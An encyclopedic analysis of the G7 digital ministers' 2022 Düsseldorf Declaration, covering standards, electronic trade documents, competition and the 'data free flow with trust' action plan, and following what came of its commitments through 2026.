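# The G7 Digital Ministers' Düsseldorf Declaration of May 2022 on data flows, standards and artificial intelligence

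## The Düsseldorf meeting and the documents it adopted

The Düsseldorf Declaration is a political statement on digital policy that the digital ministers of the Group of Seven (G7) adopted on 11 May 2022, at the end of a two-day meeting in Düsseldorf, Germany. Its official title is "Ministerial Declaration". In 38 paragraphs, the ministers set out common positions on the environmental cost of digital technology, technical standards, cross-border data flows, competition, online safety and electronic trade documents. Artificial intelligence comes up only once, in the last paragraph, as a subject for the following year. The declaration has two annexes. A separate statement on cyber resilience, responding to Russia's invasion of Ukraine, came out on 10 May.

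### The G7 and the force of its texts

The G7 is a forum of seven large, rich democracies: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The European Union also takes part. In a compendium of their work, the G7 competition authorities (2022) described the forum as a place for "close-knit discussions" on matters from finance to technology. It has no founding treaty, permanent secretariat or power to make law.

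The G7's limited continuity comes from its presidency, which passes to another member each year. The country holding it sets the agenda and hosts the leaders' summit and the ministers' meetings on individual policy fields. Germany held the presidency in 2022. According to the German G7 Presidency's *Meetings of the G7 digital affairs ministers*, Volker Wissing, the federal minister for digital affairs and transport, would lead the digital working group until 31 December, so work continued well after the May meeting. Much of the agenda came from the British presidency, which had attached four annexes to the G7's *Ministerial Declaration* (2021), on standards, data, internet safety and electronic trade documents. All four subjects returned in Düsseldorf.

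A ministerial declaration is a text that the ministers for one policy field agree by consensus. It is not a treaty, so no parliament ratifies it and no court can hear a complaint that a member has ignored it. Its force is political, because a government that abandons a position it took in public loses some credibility, and officials can cite the agreed wording in later negotiations. Anything that binds a company or a citizen still has to come from ordinary legislation. The Bundesregierung's *G-7-Digitalministertreffen in Japan* (2023), which answers questions in parliament about the following year's ministerial meeting, gives an example. Asked how it would act on the ministers' aims for durable and energy-efficient hardware, the German government pointed to European and German laws and strategies, including the EU's ecodesign regulation. The European Commission had proposed that regulation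 in March 2022, a year before the meeting, so it is hard to credit the G7 with it.

### Two days in May

Achim Berg, president of the digital industry association Bitkom (2022), noted that a digital minister was representing Germany for the first time and was also chairing the meeting. In earlier years, he said, it had never been clear who in the government was responsible. According to the Japanese Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Results of G7 Digital Affairs Ministers Meeting* (2022), the meeting was also attended by officials from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which supplies much of the analysis behind G7 digital work, and by Business 7, which represents business to the G7.

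The war in Ukraine dominated the first day. Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's digital minister, joined by video from Kyiv for a session on the resilience of digital infrastructure. interface's *Keynote on Cyber Resilience at G7* (2022) records that the security researcher Sven Herpig opened the session with a talk on protecting critical activities. By half past five the ministers had a joint declaration. Wissing's ministry, the BMDV (2022), kept a running log of the meeting, and four of the six headlines in its press review for 10 May concerned the war or cyber security.

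Two of those headlines were about technology for Ukraine. Wissing had told reporters that he had asked Fedorov for a new list of the equipment Ukraine needed. The opposition in the Bundestag later asked what had come of this. Four months after the meeting, the Bundesregierung (2022) replied that the list had not arrived and that it had no information of its own about deliveries by other G7 members. It said that IT equipment from the German foreign ministry would reach Ukraine that September but withheld further details on security grounds, so its answer does not establish how much help Germany gave. Global News' *Canada wants G7 nations to have a quick-reaction cybersecurity team* (2022) reported another idea from the meeting, a proposal by François-Philippe Champagne, the Canadian minister, for a quick-reaction group on cyber security. Neither of the Düsseldorf declarations provides for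 one.

The declaration that the ministers agreed on 10 May (G7, 2022) is less than two pages long, sets no budget or deadline, and creates no new body. The ministers committed to making digital infrastructure more resilient by working with businesses, sharing knowledge of threats and expanding their coordinated response to attacks within existing arrangements. They also promised to continue helping Ukraine defend its networks and to strengthen the multi-stakeholder model of internet governance, in which companies, engineers and civil society have a say alongside governments. They relied on others for the practical detail, calling for swift implementation of an OECD recommendation on the digital security of critical activities and welcoming two United Nations reports from 2021 on the conduct of states in cyberspace.

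### Reading the main declaration

The G7's *Ministerial Declaration* (2022) covers far more topics, and its commitments vary considerably in strength, which diplomats signal by their choice of verb.

| Wording | What it refers to | What one could check afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| "We will compile" | An overview of competition laws for digital markets (paragraph 27) | Whether the overview exists |
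| "We endorse" | Principles for laws on electronic trade documents (34) | Whether national laws follow them |
| "We support" | Discussions on competition enforcement in autumn 2022 (28) | Whether the discussions took place |
| "We welcome" | A dialogue on online safety already scheduled for autumn 2022 (31) | Little: the plan existed anyway |
| "We take note of" | An online conference with stakeholders on 6 April 2022 (13) | Nothing |

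In the part on the environment, ministers said they "will seek ways" to use digital technology for a net-zero economy. Despite the future tense, this commitment is too vague for anyone to show that they failed to meet it. In the next paragraph, they made a firmer commitment to bring experts together, including at an event in the second half of 2022, to develop a toolkit that would help companies, especially small ones, reduce their environmental footprint with digital tools. The experts were also to exchange approaches to the energy use of data centres and telecommunications networks, and to the production, reuse and disposal of hardware.

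On online safety, the ministers mostly addressed companies, without imposing new duties on platforms. They called on platforms to obey existing rules and strengthen their voluntary measures, and asked that decisions about illegal and harmful content be transparent, consistent with the platforms' own terms of service and respectful of freedom of expression.

The declaration's section on data introduces Annex 1, an action plan on "data free flow with trust". The aim is to let data cross borders freely while protecting privacy, security and intellectual property.

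### Standards, and the dispute behind paragraph 18

A technical standard is a shared specification that lets products from different makers work together, such as a protocol for exchanging data between networks. Much of the work on internet standards takes place in bodies such as the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), where engineers debate proposals until they reach rough consensus. No government has a veto, and adopting the standards is voluntary. In paragraph 18, the ministers backed this model of "open private sector-led, voluntary and consensus-based standards".

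Paragraph 19 links the model to trade law. Under the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, members must generally base their technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist. Whoever writes the standards therefore has some influence over who can sell what, and where. The agreement includes a code of good practice for standards bodies, and the committee that oversees the agreement has adopted principles for developing international standards. The ministers cited both the code and the principles, and highlighted transparency, openness, relevance and decision by consensus. In paragraph 20 they turned to a weakness of the open model, which is that small firms often lack the time and money to take part. The only remedies they offered were discussion and two events, a workshop the German presidency had held in April and a larger meeting planned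 for September.

In the sharpest sentence, at the end of paragraph 18, the ministers "state again" their opposition to "government-imposed approaches that fundamentally seek to reshape how technical standards are developed". The word "again" refers to the framework on digital technical standards that the G7 (2021) adopted under the British presidency. That framework contains nearly the same sentence and is also the source of the passage on the WTO. Neither text names a country or a company.

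The most likely target is a Chinese proposal called "New IP". According to a history by the Internet Society, a non-profit that supports the open internet, the equipment maker Huawei brought the idea to the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency whose members are states, in September 2019. Two Chinese telecoms operators and a Chinese research institute supported it. Huawei wanted the ITU to start redesigning the Internet Protocol, which every network on the internet uses to address and forward data, so that the internet could carry services such as holograms and remote surgery by 2030.

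Critics said that the proposed addresses would not work with existing ones and that the internet might break up into separate networks running different protocols. European telecoms operators feared having to replace equipment before they had paid it off. They also objected to the venue, arguing that protocols should continue to be developed from the bottom up in the IETF and similar bodies, without top-down direction from the ITU. Marco Hogewoning, writing on RIPE Labs, the site of Europe's registry of internet addresses, considered the beliefs behind the technology more dangerous than the technology itself, because they broke with openness and user control. Just Security's *China's Dystopian New IP Plan Shows Need for Renewed US Commitment* warned that once one redesign of the internet had gone through the ITU, other proposals could take the same route.

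In December 2020 two ITU study groups declined to take up the work and agreed to stop discussing it until at least a conference in March 2022. But parts of it resurfaced in the ITU during 2021, under names such as "polymorphic networking". The agreed pause ended two months before the ministers met in Düsseldorf.

Reading the sentence in paragraph 18 as a reference to New IP is an inference, but the 2021 framework supports it. In that framework, the governments singled out internet protocols as an area for joint work and asked for an internet that stays "unfragmented". Some of the alarm about New IP was overdone, because China already censors and monitors its internet on the existing protocols and doesn't need a new one to do so. The ministers have a better case on the narrower question of who decides on standards. They objected to governments imposing a new way of making standards, but not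 to governments taking part. In 2021 they had promised to contribute to standards work themselves wherever it affected their citizens or their values.

### Electronic trade documents

Annex 2 deals with shippers' heavy use of paper documents. When a carrier takes goods on board, it issues a bill of lading. Whoever holds the original can claim the cargo, so a trader can sell goods at sea by handing over the bill. An ordinary computer file cannot replace it, because anyone can copy the file and two people might then present equally good "originals". The law has to recognise an electronic record that has a single authoritative version and that only one person controls at a time. A United Nations model law on electronic transferable records sets out these conditions, but each country must enact its own version, and a digital bill is of little use if it is not accepted at the port of arrival.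 The G7 (2021) had therefore already argued that countries should coordinate their reforms.

The six principles in Annex 2 to the G7's *Ministerial Declaration* (2022) are advice to legislators. Of the Düsseldorf texts, the annex comes closest to something a ministry could turn into a bill. Laws should be clear, should not favour a particular technology, and should give an electronic record the same standing as the paper it replaces. They should also accept foreign records that meet the same substantive requirements. The other two principles concern compatible technical systems and public consultation on drafts.

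### One promise followed to its result

In the section on competition, the ministers accepted that existing law might not be enough to deal with large online platforms and that new rules "may be required". Their firm commitment, in paragraph 27, was to an overview of each other's laws, which *Cooperation on Digital Competition* (2022), an article in *Antitrust Chronicle*, called the declaration's "concrete objective".

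The OECD's competition staff prepared the overview that the ministers had promised, and a first version came out in October 2022, according to the OECD's *Digital economy, innovation and competition*. The autumn discussion that the ministers had supported in paragraph 28 took place on 12 October, at a summit mentioned in Bruegel's *How best to ensure international digital competition cooperation*. In the G7's *Ministerial Declaration* (2023), adopted under Japan's presidency, the ministers called the overview the "G7 inventory of new rules for digital markets" and planned to update it.

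According to the OECD's *Analytical note on the G7 inventory of new rules for digital markets* (2023), the inventory includes only rules that apply before any investigation of a particular company's conduct and that are in force or under active discussion. OECD staff sorted each law under nine headings, such as which firms it covers and what access to data it requires, and sent the entries to the responsible ministries or authorities for checking. The 2023 edition covers the EU, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, plus South Korea and Brazil from outside the G7.

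All these regimes cover only firms with some form of market power, whether or not they are dominant in the traditional legal sense. To identify these firms, most G7 regimes in the inventory combine numerical thresholds, such as turnover or number of users, with a judgement about the firm's position, while Germany relies on judgement alone. In the EU and Japan, a company must assess itself and notify the authorities, but elsewhere in the G7 the authority usually starts the process.

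The inventory was supposed to foster "greater coordination", but there is less evidence that it did. According to the G7's *2025 compendium of approaches to improving competition in digital markets* (2025), the EU, Germany, the United Kingdom and Japan all had specific rules for digital platforms by 2025, but applied them in different ways. The promise of an overview of laws was also easy to keep, because it didn't require any government to change them.

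### Endorsement at Elmau

The ministers had recommended that the heads of government take up their subjects at the summit in Schloss Elmau, Bavaria. In the communiqué of 28 June 2022, the leaders of the G7 (2022) endorsed two of the four Düsseldorf texts by name, the declaration on cyber resilience and the action plan on data. The endorsement gave neither text additional legal force.

The leaders looked forward to the competition overview. They repeated the ministers' support for multi-stakeholder standards but left out the sentence against government-imposed approaches. The digital part of their communiqué does not mention electronic trade documents. The ministers had only recognised that digital technologies were using more energy, but the leaders wrote that this rising demand "must be significantly reduced".

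## What "data free flow with trust" means and what the action plan promised

The action plan that the leaders endorsed at Elmau takes its central phrase, "data free flow with trust" (DFFT), from a speech that Shinzo Abe, then Japan's prime minister, gave at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 23 January 2019. JapanGov's *The World Economic Forum Annual Meeting and Other Events* (2019) contains the full speech. Abe wanted governments to put personal data, intellectual property and national security intelligence "under careful protection", and to апply DFFT only to "non-personal, anonymous data" from fields such as medicine and traffic, which would cross borders without restriction. He wanted governments to work out the rules in the World Trade Organization (WTO), through a process he called the Osaka Track after the city where Japan would host the G20 summit that June.

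The G20 is a forum of large economies that includes China, India and Russia. In Osaka its leaders adopted Abe's phrase without his limit to non-personal data. Their declaration (G20, 2019) listed privacy and data protection among the problems that cross-border flows raise, so the phrase now covered personal data too. The leaders agreed to encourage the "interoperability of different frameworks" and called for respect for legal frameworks, "both domestic and international". The word "domestic" made the text easier to sign for governments that require companies to store or process data inside the country, because they could argue that these data localisation laws are domestic legal frameworks too.

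India, Indonesia and South Africa still refused to sign a separate declaration launching the Osaka Track. According to Digital Watch's *The G20 Osaka Data Track raises controversy*, they worried that a side process would undermine existing WTO talks and that developing countries would have less freedom to set their own data policies. India also had data localisation rules to defend. Work on DFFT moved mainly to the G7, which includes neither China nor Russia.

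### The British roadmap of 2021

Under the British presidency, the G7 digital ministers drew up a roadmap for "data free flow with trust". It had four areas of work, which the 2022 plan calls "pillars".

- **Data localisation.** The ministers wanted evidence of its economic and social effects, and of alternatives to it.
- **Regulatory cooperation.** They promised to look for common features in national rules on data transfers. They also promised two events for regulators before the end of 2021, one of them under the leadership of the British data protection authority.
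- **Government access to data.** Police and intelligence services sometimes demand personal data from companies. The ministers backed an OECD group that was drafting common principles for such demands.
- **Data sharing in priority sectors.** The pandemic had shown the value of sharing health data. The ministers planned workshops to choose further sectors and suggested transport, education and natural disasters, among others.

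### The five actions of 2022

The Düsseldorf plan of the G7 is under two pages long. It restates the four pillars and then lists five actions.

The ministers first promised to support work to gather evidence on the opportunities and problems of cross-border data flows, on existing rules, and on the effects of data localisation, especially on small firms.

The next item was "building on commonalities", which means finding what national rules already share and using it to connect them. The ministers gave the example of standard contractual clauses, which are ready-made contract terms, approved by a public authority, in which the recipient of personal data promises to protect the data. Many countries publish their own version, and the ministers thought "further analysis" of these might help. They also renewed their support for the OECD group on government access.

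Under regulatory cooperation, officials and data protection authorities would continue to meet, including at dedicated roundtables. Possible topics included web tracking, cross-border "sandboxes" (trials of new products under a regulator's supervision) and privacy-enhancing technologies, which let an organisation use data while exposing less of it. For example, they can compute on encrypted records or add random noise to statistics so that nobody can pick out an individual. The ministers also encouraged participation in the UN PET Lab, a programme in which statistical offices test such methods.

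The action on digital trade linked DFFT to principles that the G7's trade ministers had agreed in 2021 and to talks on electronic commerce among a group of WTO members. The ministers promised to coordinate their positions and keep supporting the talks.

Finally, they would share knowledge about international data spaces. In a data space, organisations voluntarily share data under common rules and technical formats, usually without putting it all in a central database. German car makers and their suppliers were building one at the time, called Catena-X, to exchange data along the supply chain.

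The main novelty was data spaces, which the ministers called a "new focus". Digital trade also became a separate action, whereas the 2021 roadmap had mentioned it only in relation to consistency with the trade ministers' work. The plan also named standard contractual clauses for the first time. Privacy-enhancing technologies were already listed in the 2021 roadmap, under data sharing.

The 2022 plan lacks some of the more concrete content of the roadmap it replaced, so it is easier to fulfil. In 2021 the ministers had promised events within the year and named sectors for their workshops. The 2022 plan has no dates, no workshops on priority sectors and no body in charge of any action. Most of its verbs are "support", "continue" and "build", and its lists of topics begin with "may include" or "may involve".

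### What interoperability of rules means

The ministers' stated goal in the action on commonalities was "future interoperability", a term that people often confuse with harmonisation and mutual recognition. Harmonisation means that countries adopt the same rules, as the EU's member states did with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Mutual recognition means that countries keep different laws but accept each other's as good enough.

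*Interoperability of privacy and data protection frameworks*, an OECD note by Robinson, Kizawa and Ronchi (2021), defined interoperability as the ability of different privacy regimes to "work together at multiple levels through policy and practical arrangements". It is broader than mutual recognition, which is one way to achieve it. Contracts and company certificates are others. Experts at an OECD roundtable in 2018 broadly agreed that interoperable rules need not be identical "or even harmonised".

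Governments still disagree about how similar the rules have to be. *Interoperability of Data Governance Regimes* (Bacchus, Borchert and colleagues, 2024) described the definition of interoperability as an open problem. The EU holds that another country's law and practice must offer protection "essentially equivalent" to its own. Some countries in the Asia-Pacific region will share personal data on the basis of voluntary certificates and company promises, even where the recipient's country has no privacy law. A European and an American minister could therefore both endorse "future interoperability" in Düsseldorf without agreeing on what either government would have to change.

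### A hospital sends data to Japan and the United States

Suppose a German hospital sends some patient records to a private company in Japan for processing and others to one in the United States. Because the records are personal data leaving the EU, the GDPR requires a legal tool for each transfer.

The simplest tool is an adequacy decision, a formal finding that a country outside the EU protects personal data well enough. According to the European Commission's *Adequacy decisions*, the Commission proposes the decision, the EU's data protection board gives an opinion, representatives of the member states approve it, and the Commission adopts it. Data can then go to that country without further safeguards, much as they can to another EU country. Without a decision, a hospital would usually rely on standard contractual clauses.

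| Recipient of the records | Tool in May 2022 | Tool in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Private company in Japan | Adequacy decision of January 2019 | The same decision |
| US company certified under the EU-US Data Privacy Framework | Standard contractual clauses (the framework did not yet exist) | Adequacy decision of July 2023 |
| US company without that certificate | Standard contractual clauses | Standard contractual clauses |

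These rules cover only transfers. The hospital also needs a lawful basis for using the records and a contract with the processor, and German law can set stricter limits for health data.

The European Commission's *First review of the functioning of the adequacy decision for Japan* (2023) describes the Japanese decision as covering transfers to businesses, so a hospital that sent the same records to a public university in Japan would need another tool. MLex's *Japan, EU data-protection chiefs agree to expand data-flow arrangement to academia* (2025) reported that the two sides concluded talks in September 2025 on extending the arrangement to academia and research. But the Japanese data protection authority, the PPC, still listed that extension as an aim in its 2026 strategy, along with an extension to the public sector.

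The tool for transfers to the United States changed because the EU's Court of Justice struck down two earlier transatlantic agreements, in 2015 and 2020, according to Euronews' *EU court upholds smooth transfer of data from Europe to US* (2025). Both times the judges objected to the reach of American surveillance. That left the hospital without an adequacy decision in May 2022, so it had to use contract clauses and judge for itself whether American authorities might access the records.

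The current framework replaced that assessment for certified companies, but it has also been challenged. The EU's General Court upheld the decision in September 2025 (King & Spalding, *Framework Intact, For Now*, 2025), but Philippe Latombe, the French member of parliament who brought the case, appealed that October. In 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the framework against companies, cannot be independent of the president. The Austrian privacy group noyb argued in *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* (2026) that the ruling had major implications for the framework. Its founder, Max Schrems, who brought down both earlier agreements, announced a new legal action in July (Rath, *Datentransfers in die USA*, 2026). In November, officials who run the framework on both sides told a privacy conference that it remained sound (Duball,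 *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*, 2026). They have an obvious interest in saying so, but the decision was still in force.

The Düsseldorf plan changed none of these tools. The Japanese decision was already three years old. The American framework came from separate talks between the EU and the United States, which had announced an agreement in principle in March 2022, two months before the ministers met. For contract clauses, the ministers offered only analysis.

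### The argument for DFFT

Supporters of DFFT argue that cross-border data flows bring large gains, but that governments restrict them because they don't trust one another with the data. If shared safeguards can create that trust without a common law, they argue, governments should agree on the safeguards and remove the restrictions.

The flows are almost certainly valuable, but the cost of a particular restriction is much harder to estimate. Exports of digitally delivered services reached $3.8 trillion in 2022, almost four times their value in 2005, according to WTO figures cited by Bacchus and colleagues. Robinson and colleagues reported that productivity grows about 5% to 10% faster in firms that use data than in firms that do not, but they warned that reliable estimates were scarce. Their comparison does not separate domestic from cross-border data use, and well-run firms may be quicker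 to adopt data. The ministers, too, called moving data across borders "essential for economic growth and innovation" in their 2021 roadmap, but two sentences later asked for further evidence on localisation. A year later, they again put evidence at the top of their list.

Distrust between governments explains only some restrictions on data flows. The World Economic Forum's *Data Free Flow with Trust (DFFT)* states that "Jurisdictions do not trust each other to act appropriately on data governance," and the transatlantic court cases fit this description well. But the same paper also lists industrial policy among the motives for restrictions. A government that wants to keep data at home to build up its own companies will not drop its restrictions because a foreign privacy law improves. India's position in 2019 was partly motivated by industrial policy.

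Critics also argue that differences between the G7 members' own laws are the real obstacle. In Düsseldorf, the G7 ministers acknowledged their "varied approaches to data governance", repeating words from 2021. When the OECD asked countries in 2019 about the main challenges to cross-border flows of personal data, they most often named uncertainty about privacy regimes, followed by incompatibility between those regimes. This objection is largely correct, but legal differences can also cause distrust. European judges distrusted the American arrangements because of what American law allowed. More meetings between officials can clear up uncertainty, but only a government or a legislature can change the law that causes the distrust.

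The arrangement between the EU and Japan suggests that safeguards can create trust without a common law. Japan kept its own privacy act and added supplementary rules for data from the EU, and each side now accepts the other's data protection. However, the arrangement required binding rules and a detailed legal comparison, and it still excludes Japan's public sector.

Technology can reduce how much trust a data transfer needs. *Data Free Flow With Trust* (Kono, 2025), an essay by a former Japanese digital minister, argued that treaties alone are no longer enough and that governments must combine them with tools such as encryption and anonymisation. Foreign surveillance law matters less if the hospital's processor can do its work on encrypted records, but not if its staff have to read them.

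Another difficulty is that nobody has defined "trust". Neither the Osaka declaration nor the two G7 plans contain a test for deciding which country, company or transfer deserves it. *How the G7 Can Use "Data Free Flow With Trust"* (2023), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, says that leading governments still could not show what DFFT meant in practice. It also says that policymakers admit in private that the idea is now largely defined by opposition to China. ITIF names none of these policymakers, so that claim is hard to check. The claim about DFFT's practical meaning is easier to accept, because the 2022 plan would not help a hospital lawyer decide whether a transfer was lawful.

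### Industry, ITIF and privacy advocates

The vagueness lets people with different aims support the same text. Ulrich Kelber, the German data protection commissioner, saw DFFT as a way to protect privacy. In a statement from his office, the BfDI (2022), he welcomed the plan on the day the ministers adopted it, but said that a global data space was possible only under democratic principles and the rule of law. The CCIA, an association of computer and communications companies, was mainly interested in trade. It also welcomed the work, and asked the G7 to "combat digital protectionism" and lower barriers.

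The CCIA was also one of the 12 industry associations behind DIGITALEUROPE's *Joint call to the G7* (2022). They argued that data flows support services that governments urgently needed after the pandemic and the invasion of Ukraine, above all health care and cyber security. They said that data-reliant products and services make up a quarter of the inputs to health care. Medical research often needs records from several countries, so requiring data to stay in its country of origin can slow a study or prevent it. The associations asked for global rules on data flows and WTO commitments against unjustified localisation. They estimated that the EU could gain €720 billion in extra growth, but this is a weaker argument than the medical one because the figure comes from DIGITALEUROPE's own study and its members would profit from the policy.

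ITIF counted at least 20 sets of model contract clauses, covering data transfers from 71 countries, and found that 74 countries have some list of approved destinations. Contracts that once ran to a few dozen pages now run to hundreds. This paperwork takes time that companies, particularly small ones, could use to protect data. The EU's clauses also require each company to assess the risk that a foreign government will access the data. ITIF wants common clauses that many regulators would accept, common criteria for the lists, and wider use of the Global Cross-Border Privacy Rules, under which an approved outside body certifies a company's data protection.

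ITIF doesn't expect countries to adopt one law. It criticises the EU for trying to spread the GDPR, but also faults the United States for having no strategy. The weak point is certification. ITIF cites a study that found a 61% overlap between the requirements of the GDPR and those of the system's Asia-Pacific predecessor. It attributes some of the gap to procedure, but a European regulator would still want to know which requirements make up the other 39%.

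The Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research and advocacy group, argued in a February 2023 statement on its *G7 and Artificial Intelligence* page that DFFT "was intended to ensure the protection of personal privacy" in cross-border flows. It asked the G7 to safeguard personal data, let non-personal information flow freely and set standards for measuring progress. Abe's speech supports this reading better than the industry's. The patient in the hospital example is also harmed if something goes wrong, but has no say in the contract between the hospital and the processor.

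American health data show why this matters. Bacchus and colleagues point out that US medical privacy rules stop applying once the information moves into another context, and that marketing companies can legally sell lists of people with particular illnesses. One list covered 1.8 million "clinical depression sufferers". The example also shows a problem with the distinction between personal and non-personal data that Abe and CAIDP both rely on. Some of these companies get around the rules by removing names and reattaching them later, so a record that was anonymous when it left the hospital may not stay anonymous.

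## What became of the action plan on data

The ministers put nobody in charge of the Düsseldorf plan's five actions, so its results depended on what other organisations did afterwards. The OECD, the data protection authorities and a group of WTO members did most of the work, and much of it had started before the ministers met.

| Action | Main result | Did the work predate the plan? |
|---|---|---|
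| Evidence | OECD reports from 2022 to 2025 | Partly: the OECD was already studying the subject |
| Commonalities | OECD declaration on government access, December 2022 | Yes: work began in February 2021 |
| Regulatory cooperation | Permanent yearly meeting of data protection authorities, agreed in September 2022 | The meetings did, the decision to make them permanent did not |
| Digital trade | Agreement on electronic commerce, concluded in July 2024 and not yet in force | Yes: the initiative dates from December 2017 |
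| Data spaces | Discussion among data protection authorities, September 2022 | No |

### Evidence on data flows

Seven months after Düsseldorf, the OECD published *Fostering cross-border data flows with trust* (2022), a report on the interoperability of privacy rules, government access to data, and data localisation. It concluded that national rules differ but share "commonalities, complementarities and elements of convergence", a phrase the ministers had used in their plan. The shared wording shows how closely the two organisations worked together, but not which of them set the agenda. According to The Living Library's *Cross-border data flows*, the OECD also took stock of existing policies to support the G7 countries' work on cross-border data flows.

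On 27 April 2023 the OECD published *Moving forward on data free flow with trust*, a study of how companies experience privacy rules when they send data abroad. Researchers consulted businesses, a method that can reveal what kinds of problems companies have but not how common each problem is. The companies said that existing frameworks were difficult to use globally. They asked for coherent and predictable rules, a balance between certainty and flexibility, and more cooperation between regulators. A&O Shearman's *Global policy makers take further steps to support data free flow* (2023), by a consultant who contributed to the study, adds that companies wanted regulators to care about effective protection "rather than mere formal compliance". It also describes the study as only the start of an evidence base.

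The study covers the companies that bear the cost of privacy rules, but not the other people who get most of the protection. It also does not answer the question about localisation that the ministers had asked in 2021 and 2022. When the ministers met in Takasaki, Japan, three days after its publication, they welcomed the study but wrote in an annex (G7 (2023)) that they still needed "tangible progress" in understanding the effects of localisation.

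A fuller answer came in February 2025, almost three years after Düsseldorf. ITIF's *Data Flow Data Storage Prohibitions Could Have Sizeable Impact on Global GDP* (2025) describes an OECD report that combined a business questionnaire with a WTO model of global trade. The researchers estimated how rules on data flows and localisation affect trade and economic output, using four scenarios for the flow rules. The estimates depend on these scenarios and the model's assumptions, but they address what the ministers had asked.

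### The OECD declaration on government access

The most substantial text to come out of any of the five actions is the OECD's *Declaration on Government Access to Personal Data Held by Private Sector Entities* (2022). Ministers and other representatives of all 38 OECD members and the European Union adopted it on 14 December 2022 in Gran Canaria, Spain. It deals with cases in which police or intelligence services obtain personal data from companies and other private organisations, including data stored abroad if national law allows the authorities to demand it. The signatories agreed on seven principles:

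1. Legal basis: binding law, adopted by democratic institutions, sets the purposes, conditions and limits of access.
2. Legitimate aims: authorities seek data only for specified aims and take no more than those aims justify. They do not use access to suppress dissent, or to disadvantage people solely for characteristics such as ethnicity or religion.
3. Approvals: the law lays down who must approve access in advance. Serious intrusions need stricter approval, which may mean a judge, and the law defines any exceptions for emergencies.
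4. Data handling: only authorised staff handle the data, and they keep it no longer than the law permits.
5. Transparency: the public can read the legal framework, oversight bodies report on compliance, and companies may publish total numbers of requests.
6. Oversight: bodies such as courts, parliamentary committees and independent authorities can investigate and deal with breaches.
7. Redress: individuals have effective remedies, such as deletion of the data or, in some cases, compensation. Because of secrecy, however, a person may never learn whether the authorities looked at their data.

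An OECD committee began work on this declaration in February 2021, more than a year before the Düsseldorf plan, so the plan did not cause it. The committee started after a review of the organisation's privacy guidelines found that countries had no common statement of their safeguards. Experts from 33 member countries and the EU met 18 times in 2021 and 2022. According to ICC's *Global business welcomes adoption of OECD Principles on Government Access* (2022), the talks were the first on the subject at the OECD to bring privacy officials together with those from national security and law enforcement. In Düsseldorf the ministers offered the group continued support.

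Eurojust's *OECD Declaration on Government Access to Personal Data* notes that the declaration is not legally binding. The signatories drew the principles from their "existing laws and practices" and may apply them in different ways, so a government could sign without changing anything. That probably made agreement among 38 countries possible, but for the same reason the declaration cannot settle the dispute between the EU and the United States, since European judges had twice found existing American practice inadequate.

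The declaration's one practical consequence for data transfers is that signatories whose laws require safeguards for data going abroad "take into account" whether the destination effectively applies the principles. A German hospital sending records to an American company could cite the declaration when it assesses the risk of surveillance, but it would still need contract clauses or an adequacy decision.

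The signatories also left a gap where authorities buy personal data on the open market, collect it from public sources or receive it from a company that volunteers it. They noted only that stakeholders had called for more work on safeguards in these cases. One such case would be an agency buying one of the lists of people with depression that American marketing companies sell.

### The regulators' meeting in Bonn

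The G7 Data Protection and Privacy Authorities met in Bonn on 7 and 8 September 2022, chaired by Germany's Ulrich Kelber. Their *Promoting Data Free Flow with Trust and knowledge sharing* (2022) took up the ministers' search for common features in tools such as standard contractual clauses. The EU, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations and a network of Ibero-American regulators had each issued their own clauses. The authorities supported comparing such tools at the OECD and in the Global Privacy Assembly, the worldwide network of privacy regulators. They also said that businesses should be able to choose between tools, but they did not draft a common set of clauses.

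The regulators also made their roundtable permanent. The heads of the authorities would meet every year, and their experts would stay in contact between meetings. They described this as the "practical implementation" of the regulatory cooperation that the ministers had promised, so it is the result most clearly linked to the plan. But the authorities had already met under the British presidency in 2021, before the plan existed, and their working groups had continued into the first half of 2022. The regulators also asked governments to consult them early and regularly when discussing data in international bodies.

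The regulators wanted more on government access than the ministers had offered. They argued that clear and precise legislation should limit access for national security and public safety to what is "strictly necessary and proportionate", and they asked for work on multilateral instruments that would also guarantee such limits internationally. The OECD declaration that followed three months later includes necessity and proportionality among its standards but leaves their interpretation to national law, so it does not provide the guarantee the regulators sought.

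Their work on technology was more practical. They promised to promote privacy-enhancing technologies and asked industry to develop standards and certificates so that organisations could tell whether they were using them properly. They also warned of an "ever-present risk" that someone could re-identify people in data stripped of their names, as some American marketing companies do.

### The trade agreement without rules on data flows

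The plan's fourth action was to keep supporting talks on electronic commerce among a group of WTO members. These talks could have produced binding commitments on data flows, which the G7 cannot create by itself. The group concluded an agreement in July 2024. According to Digital Watch's *E-commerce agreement expected to move forward on an interim basis*, it covers electronic signatures, paperless trade, personal data protection and a ban on customs duties on electronic transmissions. It is therefore closer to the Düsseldorf principles on electronic trade documents than to the action plan on data.

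Negotiators dropped the provisions on cross-border data flows from the draft. Kanth, who covered the negotiations for the Third World Network, a campaign group, attributes their removal to the Biden administration, which had also endorsed the Düsseldorf plan. The agreement contains rules meant to protect personal data but lacks the promise of free flow that DFFT was supposed to combine with them.

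The agreement's supporters then failed to make it part of WTO law, which requires the consent of all 166 members. The text published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs records two unsuccessful requests, in February and December 2025. At a ministerial conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon, on 28 March 2026, the supporters decided to go ahead with the agreement among themselves until the WTO accepts it. DFAT's *Adoption of the WTO Agreement on E-Commerce with interim arrangements* (2026), a joint statement by Australia, Japan and Singapore, lists 66 participants. eTrade for all (2026) later put the number at 67, accounting for about 70% of world trade.

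The United States stayed out. Kanth says its objections included the exceptions for security and personal data protection. But it still supported some rules on digital trade. Brazil and Turkey blocked the same conference from extending a 28-year-old moratorium on customs duties for electronic transmissions. According to Reuters' *Group of WTO states agrees not to impose e-commerce duties* (2026), the United States then joined Britain, Japan, Mexico and others in a separate promise by 23 countries not to charge one another such duties.

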